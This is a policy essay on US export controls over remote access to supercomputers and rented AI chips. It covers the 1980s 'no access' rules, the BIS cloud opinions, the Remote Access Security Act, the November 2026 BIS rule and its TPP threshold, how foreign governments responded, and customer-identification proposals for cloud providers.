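In March 1984 US officials decided to seek a supercomputer agreement with Japan that would keep citizens of Communist countries from acquiring or using the machines. Japan agreed to attach a "no access" clause to its foreign sales, covering nationals of every country under CoCom restrictions, including China. West Germany had joined the arrangement by 1985, and the governments kept it secret. *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified US State Department papers, describes the arrangement and argues that refusing a sale was futile if scientists from the refused country could run military programs on a supercomputer somewhere else.

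Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds by August 1985, but the United States had no such rule for machines on its own soil. The country had 65 American-made supercomputers, not counting the Defense Department's: 30 in private companies, 29 at government sites and six at universities. The owners of two of the private machines leased time to any customer, much as cloud providers do now. Scientists from CoCom-restricted countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, which some officials thought was more than enough for significant military work.

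Officials did agree that foreign scientists were unlikely to run military programs if they believed someone was watching. An interagency committee met on 12 August 1985 to choose a policy, and for university and private machines it had three options:

- The government would bar these scientists completely, by refusing visas or attaching conditions to them.
- The government would bar them but approve exceptions case by case.
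- The scientists could have indirect access, with the managers of each supercomputer center screening their programs.

The options paper listed objections that cloud companies could still raise today. A ban would be hardest to police at commercial time-sharing centers, which knew their customers less well than universities knew their scholars. Screening would leave enforcement to center managers, and remote logins would make it harder. The committee chose the complete ban as its opening position for talks with the universities.

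The committee also considered voluntary security measures, including physical protection for every remote terminal. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, said there were far too many terminals for this to be practical. It suggested improving security on the front-end computers, through which users reached the supercomputer.

### Soviet scholars and university supercomputers

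NSF was already in a dispute with universities over the same question. In February 1985 it had announced $200 million for four supercomputer centers, at Cornell, Princeton, San Diego and the University of Illinois. That September, Physics Today reported that the universities had refused to sign NSF's draft contracts, which prohibited researchers from Warsaw Pact countries and China from using the machines.

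NSF then proposed that each center follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton center accepted, though Princeton kept the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected to the new wording too, and NSF dropped the requirement for them.

The Defense Department wanted much more, and on 29 July it said it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars off virtually all supercomputers in the country (Sanger 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*). Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, said it made no sense to let foreigners use machines in the United States that Washington would not export to their home countries. His colleague Donald Goldstein gave the example of Soviet scientists who had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere.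 Goldstein thought such work might also help them estimate the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target.

University officials objected that the ban would make professors police their own students and visitors. They also doubted that Soviet scientists would expose important military projects by running them on American computers, or that they could get enough time on the machines for extensive work (Sanger 1985, *Curb on Campus Computers*). Arthur Kusinski of NSF agreed that the centers closely guarded their scarce and expensive computer time.

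Neither doubt applies well to cloud computing. A customer with enough money can now rent thousands of chips for months, and providers generally say they do not look at what customers run. According to Physics Today, Kusinski also pointed out that foreign citizens with NSF grants could probably buy supercomputer time from commercial providers such as Boeing, which he called "a loophole that will need to be sewn tight by any policy".

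The council of the American Physical Society opposed the policy in November 1985, when it was still a proposal. The council accepted that the government could classify information essential to national defense, but said that restricting unclassified facilities would harm research and eventually threaten America's technological lead, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*.

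### Safeguard plans for exported computers

Controls on users lasted longer for computers that went abroad. A White House statement on consultations between the United States and Japan in 1991 described strict safeguards against misuse for supercomputers going to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern. Officials later turned these safeguards into a standard document, the Security Safeguard Plan, which a foreign buyer signed as a condition of the licence. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the version for third-tier countries, which included China, Russia and India:

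- The buyer could not allow remote computational access without BIS's permission. If BIS gave permission, the buyer had to keep audit trails of all users.
- Computational access meant being able to create, load or execute a program. Looking up stored data or entering bank transactions did not count.
- The buyer's security staff had to arrange round-the-clock monitoring, inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions.
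- The buyer had to keep usage records for at least two years and let BIS review them.
- US officials could inspect the site on short notice, analyze the programs and check that every user was acceptable.

An exporter's licence application had to state whether anyone would use the computer remotely, from where, and with what level of access. According to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, each remote site might have to sign an addendum if its users could run any program they liked. If a large corporation let its staff run only certain business software, one plan for the whole company was enough. The buyer's government usually also had to certify plans for military buyers and universities.

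These conditions covered most of what an inspector would now want to know about a rental. GAO found in 1998 that officials did little to enforce them. The plans were also required only for exports that needed a licence, so as the thresholds rose, one class of computer after another no longer needed a plan. The requirement still applies to some exports and appears in the copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

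### Why BIS decided that computing capacity is not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, two ways of selling the use of many linked computers. BIS (2009) replied in January that the service itself was outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider would be exporting if it also sent controlled software or an unpublished technical manual to the customer.

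The results of the customer's work do cross a border, so the company also asked who exported them. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai rents a machine in Virginia, runs a simulation and downloads the output. BIS reasoned that the engineer gets the main benefit of that transfer, so the provider is not the exporter. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so the engineer is not the exporter either.

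A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS kept an exception for US persons, who need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. It also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might apply.

The company's fourth question concerned an older restriction on remote users. Exporters could ship some powerful computers without an individual licence if nobody from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria had physical or computational access to them. The company argued that this condition could not work in a cloud, where software sends each job to whatever machine is free and nobody can tell which customer is using which computer. BIS agreed that the condition did not apply where a provider could not identify the users of a particular system, but it still applied where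 the provider could.

This reasoning fits AI rentals poorly. A customer who rents a thousand chips for three months has an identifiable set of machines, and the provider bills for them. BIS said that facts different from those in the company's letter might bring different obligations. But the old condition never covered Chinese users, so reading it more strictly would not have closed the route that Chinese companies now use.

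Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only major export agency with formal guidance on it. BIS reaffirmed its position the next year in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS reasoned that the customer's data travels to the server and comes back processed, while the software stays on the server. Foreign governments could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without a licence, even if they would have needed one to download them.

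The two opinions follow closely from a definition of export based on shipment. That definition worked less well once the government began controlling chips for how much arithmetic they can do, because a remote customer can use that arithmetic without receiving the chip.

### What the provider knows about the customer's purpose

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included steps against remote use of American chips by adversaries, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. On 13 May it issued guidance that relied on existing end-use controls instead. BIS (2025) said that Chinese access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It listed three activities that might need a licence:

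- Someone exports advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau.
- Chips already at a data center abroad get a new user or a new use, and those involved know that it is training for such a company. The EAR call this an in-country transfer, and the chips do not have to move.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist such training.

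In each case the licence requirement also depended on knowing that someone would use the model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppose an American firm sells servers to a Malaysian provider that plans to train a model for a Beijing company. The seller might need a licence if it knows that the model is for a military intelligence agency, but the guidance would not require one if it knows only that the Beijing company wants a shopping assistant. The guidance covered only training, so a Chinese company could rent chips to run a finished model without coming under it.

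BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if they had broken no rule. The warning may have discouraged some providers, but BIS did not specify how much compute they could safely supply or which types of customer they could safely accept.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A House bill, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to that list throughout the act, so BIS could require licences for it and penalise people who provided it without one. The bill's text in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as use of an item under US jurisdiction by a foreign person, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition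 covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would not itself forbid any rental, and BIS would have to write regulations. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, how the regulations addressed it and what the regulations might cost the economy, but the committees would have no veto. The definition of remote access includes negligent access, so a merely careless provider could face civil penalties. Criminal prosecutors would still have to prove the same state of mind as before.

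The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. In the debate, Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, complained that the administration had scrapped Biden's rule without replacing it.

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the bill covers only users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with Hong Kong and Macau counted as part of China. It also gives examples of risky uses, including training models for automated cyberattacks. The House bill, H.R. 2683, covers foreign persons of any nationality, although Representative Michael Baumgartner described it during the House debate as having the same list of countries.

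Neither version had become law by late November 2026. In mid-2026 IAPS was still urging the Senate committee to amend S. 3519. On 24 November Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that many Republican senators were signalling support for tighter chip controls, possibly enough for a majority that could override a veto. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, named remote access as one of the ways China was getting advanced chips.

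BIS issued a rule in November, without waiting for Congress, that requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to rent compute above the TPP limit to a Chinese-owned company. The rule "materially narrows" the earlier exemption, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. But the licence requirement still applies to exporting the chips, so it does not cover a customer in Shanghai who rents a machine in Virginia, because nobody has exported that machine's chips. The Act would let BIS regulate that use directly.

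### Raw machines, platforms and finished models

The two bills also differ in which cloud services they cover. The Senate bill takes its definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST places platform as a service between infrastructure as a service and finished software. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the operating system and tools, and the customer brings its own programs and data.

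S. 3519 covers only infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this is too narrow, because a company barred from renting raw machines could train the same model on a managed platform. It recommends adding platforms, including managed services for developing, training or running AI models. The brief also considers three options for which items to control: only AI chips and the computers that contain them, anything on the Commerce Control List, or everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods not on the list. IAPS prefers the Commerce Control List option.

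| | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Commerce Control List | Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Persons tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | As in the Senate bill |
| Services | Any network access, apparently including finished software | Infrastructure | Infrastructure and platforms |

IAPS warns that a very broad law would give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services. Under the House text, BIS could in principle require a licence for a French engineer to use chip-design software on an American server, if the Secretary found a serious risk.

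The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 made a different objection, that a provider cannot see what its customers run. It is strongest for raw machines, where the customer installs everything, and weaker for managed platforms, where the provider runs the tools that train the model. So the objection does little to justify a law that covers infrastructure but not platforms. Any version of the Act would also require more customer checks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

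Covering finished software would extend the law to AI models. Someone who asks a chatbot a question uses a model on a distant computer without receiving a copy. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic, an American AI company, a letter saying that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or release them to foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off access to the models. IAPS notes that the letter relied on controls over military intelligence uses, and finds it unclear whether these cover people who only use a model remotely. The 2014 opinion suggests that they do not, because BIS said then that using software on someone else's server was not an export of the software.

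IAPS sees the bill as a chance to settle the question. If Congress included finished software and set clear limits, BIS would have less need to stretch other powers to cover AI models. But a dispute over chatbots could delay a widely supported measure on rented chips.

### The law in other countries

Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, sending controlled software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available to them online. British law also controls electronic transfers of software and technology. A European provider that only rents out chips sends its customer no software or technology, so the reasoning of the 2009 BIS opinion would apply there too. EU countries can also require a licence for technical assistance with controlled items that might be used for weapons of mass destruction or by the armed forces of an embargoed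 country. Whether renting out a computer counts as technical assistance is debatable.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act cover shipments, goods in transit, electronic transfers of technology and brokering. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. The requirement applies only when a chip leaves Malaysia or passes through it, so a data center operator that keeps its chips in the country can rent them to a Chinese company without this permit.

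In the 1980s, Japan applied the "no access" rule itself and turned applicants away at its border. The countries where Chinese companies now rent chips have no equivalent rule, so the United States has to regulate the operators through the American chips they buy.

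## How the November 2026 US rule on remote access works

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for the chips, not for the rental itself, and either the exporter or the data center operator may have to get it.

The rule's three other parts require a licence for most advanced chips going to five named countries, tighten the checks on factories that make such chips for foreign designers, and formally rescind the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule.

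The Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", which applies at once while the agency collects comments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual prior notice. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

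### When the chips need a licence

The control on remote access is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a licence if three things are true:

- It exports advanced AI chips or computers containing them, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new user or use within a foreign country.
- It knows that they are for a data center that will supply compute, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there ("covered customers" for short).
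- The data center will supply covered customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to a Japanese operator. If the maker knows that the operator will rent 500 of them (20 million TPP) to a Shanghai company, the maker needs a licence before shipping. If the operator will rent only 200 (8 million TPP) to the Shanghai company and has no other covered customers, the maker doesn't need one.

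The restriction depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The data center can be in any foreign country, because BIS applies the restriction to data centers "wherever located". CyberScoop instead described it as a restriction on data centers in embargoed countries.

BIS defines the control by what the data center supplies, so it appears to apply to every advanced chip going into that data center. If the Japanese operator were already renting 20 million TPP to the Shanghai company, its next shipment of advanced chips would need a licence even if they were for a Japanese bank. Operators therefore have a reason to serve the two kinds of customer from separate data centers, and Morrison Foerster suggests that those with several sites consider doing so.

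The control covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, the associated software and technology, and equivalent products that exporters classify elsewhere because they contain encryption. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory shipped on its own. It also appears to leave out Nvidia's H20, because the chip's TPP and performance density are both just under the 3A090 levels. If so, an operator could rent any number of H20s to a Chinese company without a licence under this section.

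Unlike the May 2025 guidance, the new control applies regardless of what the customer intends to do with the compute. It covers both training and running models, whether for a shopping assistant or a weapons project.

### Changes of use and foreign-made computers

If an operator has no covered customers when it imports chips but signs one up a year later, that counts as an in-country transfer. BIS therefore requires the owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence before supplying covered customers above the limit. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand.

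Operators also cannot avoid the control by buying foreign computers. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts account for no more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. But this rule covers a server assembled in Taiwan with controlled American chips, whatever share of its value the chips represent. The government also kept an existing provision that extends the EAR to AI chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's leading chips, which are made in Taiwan.

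### Checking who owns the customer

BIS requires chip exporters and foreign chip factories, as well as data centers, to investigate their customers' owners. For these purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered. It covers a Singapore company with a Beijing parent, but a small Chinese shareholder alone does not make a Singapore company a covered customer. The operator still has to find out about the shareholder, because a stake that looks small may bring control. Under the EAR, knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so an operator that never asked who owned its customer would have a weak defence.

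The duty extends to indirect access. If the Japanese operator rents 1,000 B200s to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents them to a company in Shanghai, the chips still serve a covered customer. The operator has no contract with the Shanghai company and would have to learn about that company from the reseller.

### How officials review applications, and what they exempt

Officials will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the policy for shipments. Applications to ship B200s to Shanghai, or to a Shanghai company's own site in Malaysia, face a presumption of refusal. That presumption doesn't apply if a Malaysian company owns the chips and rents them to the same Shanghai company. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but a Chinese company may find it easier to get permission to rent a chip than to own one.

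The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also train large language models. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so whether a customer needs a licence may depend on what it runs in a given week.

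### One customer or all of them together

The rule's explanatory text leaves unclear whether the limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to each covered customer or to all of a data center's covered customers combined. BIS's summary refers to compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, which suggests a combined total, but the more detailed background refers to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each. Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Morrison Foerster uses the plural, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular. The word "aggregate" in "aggregate TPP" doesn't resolve the question, since it could simply mean that the TPP of the chips is added together.

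Take a data center with three unrelated Chinese customers that rent 400 H100s each.

| Method of counting | TPP counted | Share of the limit | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer separately | 6.3 million | 53% | No |
| All three together | 19.0 million | 158% | Yes |

Counting each customer's chips separately suits the goal of hindering large training runs, because a single customer normally carries out each run. But it would also let a data center fill up with Chinese customers that each rent 700 H100s. Some of them might be working together, and two subsidiaries of the same parent might count as separate entities. Counting all customers' chips together would prevent this, but a start-up renting 50 chips could then lose access because an unrelated company rented 750 in the same building.

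Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for companies to raise in their comments. Until BIS clarifies how to aggregate, a cautious operator would count all its covered customers together, since it risks penalties if it guesses wrong.

### Linked data centers

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that operate as one by pooling resources, sharing work and keeping copies of the same data. The connection between them can be digital. Large cloud providers commonly run their sites this way. A provider that supplied 700 H100s from each of three linked sites could not treat them as three separate amounts.

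The definition works less well when the customer links the data centers itself. In the earlier example, a company rents 700 H100s from each of five competing providers and trains one model across them. The providers do not balance workloads or replicate data for one another, so their data centers are probably not linked under the rule, and each rental stays below the limit. BIS could argue that the customer's own software makes the sites share resources through digital links, but a provider could act on that reading only if it knew about the other four rentals.

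A provider might also deliberately separate its own sites. It could no longer move work between them, but each site could then supply covered customers up to the full limit.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The limit equals about 758 H100s or 300 B200s. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million, so a fifth rack would exceed the limit.

The limit is a rate of computing, so it converts into training time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes that a useful yardstick. Real training runs reach only part of a chip's theoretical speed. If a run reaches 35 per cent:

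- 12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16 bits = 750,000 teraflops, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second
- 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 = 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in practice
- 10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁷) = 3.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 441 days

The result depends heavily on the share of peak speed achieved and on the bit length of the numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a chip can complete twice as many operations for the same TPP as with 16-bit numbers. The last column of the table uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure assumed earlier for xAI's Grok 4.

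| Share of peak speed | Number length | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16 bits | 2.5 years | 124 years |
| 35% | 16 bits | 441 days | 60 years |
| 50% | 16 bits | 309 days | 42 years |
| 35% | 8 bits | 220 days | 30 years |
| 50% | 8 bits | 154 days | 21 years |

The 17 per cent row is roughly what the Marin project's plan implies, if its 792 Blackwell chips are as fast as B200s.

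Under any of these assumptions, the limit rules out a frontier training run at a single site, but it has much less effect on models a generation or two behind. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At most 757 such chips stay below the limit. With that many, a Chinese company could repeat the run in 154 days without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

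Some existing contracts are well above the limit. Tencent's agreement with a Japanese provider covers 15,000 chips. If they were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 237 million, or 20 times the limit.

### How the number will age

The limit applies to a total, so faster chips don't make it obsolete the way faster desktop computers made MTOPS thresholds obsolete. They do reduce the number of chips a customer can rent. The last row of the table assumes that the TPP of leading chips keeps doubling every 16 months, as it did between 2020 and 2024.

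| Chip | Year | TPP | Number that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | about 40,000 | 300 |
| A leading chip, if the trend continues | 2028 | about 320,000 | 38 |

By 2028, one rack of 72 leading chips would be almost twice the limit. Businesses that use AI for ordinary tasks such as answering customers' questions may well be renting a rack each by then. A limit that now covers large AI developers would begin to cover these businesses too, and operators would press for a higher limit, as computer makers did in the 1990s.

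Meanwhile the limit becomes stricter relative to the frontier. A customer that used 12,000,000 TPP for a year at 35 per cent of peak speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one sixtieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ assumed for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for frontier models was growing fivefold a year. If that continued for two more years, the same customer would have about one 1,500th of the compute used for a frontier model.

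Better algorithms and numbers stored in fewer bits, however, reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that compute keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 441 days at the limit now would take about 55 days in two years.

The government could therefore leave the figure unchanged for several years and still keep Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad well below the scale of the largest training runs, but it could not rely on the figure to keep them from training a model with a particular ability.

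### Operators that already have Chinese customers

Operators that were already supplying covered customers above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Export licensing is supposed to take up to 90 days, so an operator that applies in January might still be waiting when the period ends. A separate provision gives 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

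The legal basis for this requirement is open to dispute. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips. An operator that relied on BIS's advice may have imported its chips legally years ago, and continuing to serve the same customer involves no new shipment or change of use.

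Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments that involved remote access by Chinese companies. If BIS is right, some operators may already have broken the law. Even if BIS is wrong, it can still refuse them future chips, and the wording of its threat suggests that this is the sanction it has in mind.

Guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 had already left operators uncertain. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and said that data centers that may have received chips without a required licence did not have to stop using them "until further notice". *Enforcement pause has limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this a limited, temporary reprieve for genuine operators.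 BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which the firm said might signal closer attention to past sales.

### Chips going to five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries that BIS considers a higher than normal diversion risk (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

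The two controls work differently:

| | Section 744.24 | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centers in any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Depends on who rents the compute | Yes | No |
| Operators with an American parent | Covered | Exempt if the required reports are made |

A Malaysian company that wants 100 H100s to serve Malaysian hospitals now needs a licence. An American company building in Malaysia does not, but exempt companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If the American company rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence under section 744.24, as any other company would.

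American officials can investigate an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, which is a reasonable ground for the exemption. But the exemption gives American operators a commercial advantage, because they can order chips without waiting for a decision. The diversion risk that BIS cites comes partly from customers and resellers, which American operators also have.

The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule restored an older set of destination controls. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters again need a licence to send advanced chips to countries that raise national security concerns (Country Group D:1) or missile technology concerns (D:4), as well as to those in D:5. Exports to Japan and most of Europe need no licence based on destination, so section 744.24 is the main restriction on data centers there. The rescission also removed a classification for the trained parameters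 of advanced AI models.

BIS warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It listed import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system as possible responses. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

### Chips that foreign companies design themselves

A company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. Under earlier rules, factories had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip for data centers unless the designer was an approved or authorised company or the factory could rebut the presumption in one of several permitted ways. The November rule removes some of those ways, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This change also applies to companies that package finished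 chips. BIS says the purpose is to gain oversight of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip factories elsewhere.

### Who wrote the rule

According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the President's staff for security policy) wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

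The criticism matters in practice because BIS staff must answer exporters' questions, decide on applications and investigate violations under a text that other departments wrote. Earlier public comment might have exposed the uncertainty over how to count customers, although agencies that write their own rules also leave gaps. BIS can still amend the rule after the comment period.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But under the rule, Chinese companies can still rent those chips below the limit, or above it if the operator has a licence.

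### How the affected governments responded

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Singapore was more conciliatory. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports a government statement that the country does not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Two ministries said the next day that they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and the US authorities (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking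 ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

Malaysia has more at stake. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centers since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), the Straits Times' correspondent wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. Shares in MN Holdings, one of the Malaysian companies affected, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

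The Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affect data centers that serve third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States formally communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

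On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is nearly the reverse of the five-country control, which exempts American firms and applies to everyone else. Malaysia cannot waive an American licence requirement, but it could decline to help enforce one.

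Johari told parliament, also on 1 December, that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they had no proper records of who was buying the chips, and that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Under the new rule, licence applications go to BIS, so Malaysian officials will learn who the importers are only if the US government or the companies tell them.

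## What cloud providers can be required to learn about their customers

Malaysian officials could not determine who uses imported chips even from a complete list of importers, because an importer can rent the chips out. The data center operator deals with the customers but may know little about them. In 2021, commenters on a planned US rule said that cloud providers collected no standard set of customer information but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

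Know-your-customer rules require a business to identify its customers and their owners. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and since 2021 US officials and researchers have proposed several versions for cloud providers.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Japanese provider for 1,000 H100s for three months. The chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, above the November 2026 limit of 12,000,000, so the provider has to find out whether the company has a Chinese parent. The 2024 proposal and Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) between them suggest the following steps:

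1. The provider records the company's registered name, address, registration number, directors and source of payment.
2. It checks these details against official registers and documents, and notes the internet addresses from which the customer logs in.
3. It traces the owners. If the Singapore register shows that a holding company in another country owns 70 per cent of the shares, the provider asks for the holding company's records, and continues until it reaches a person or company at the top.
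4. It compares all the names with government lists, such as the Entity List.
5. Because the order is large, it also asks what the customer wants the chips for, where its money comes from and whether it will sublet them.
6. It keeps the records and repeats the check if the owners change or the customer orders more chips.
7. It reports what the law requires, and refuses or closes the account if it cannot establish who the customer is.

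If the third step leads to a parent company in Shanghai, the licence requirement applies. If the holding company will not produce its records, the provider must decide whether to turn the customer away. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $4.4 million.

The rules also treat ownership differently. The 2024 proposal defined a "beneficial owner" as any individual who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. If five people held 20 per cent each, the provider would have to work out which of them, if any, ran the company. The November 2026 licence requirement depends on the location of headquarters instead. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and wholly owns a company there would be a foreign beneficial owner under the 2024 proposal, but the company would not need to be treated as Chinese under the November rule unless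 it was really run from China.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to other servers before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American providers of infrastructure as a service verify the identities of their foreign customers. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers verified their own customers.

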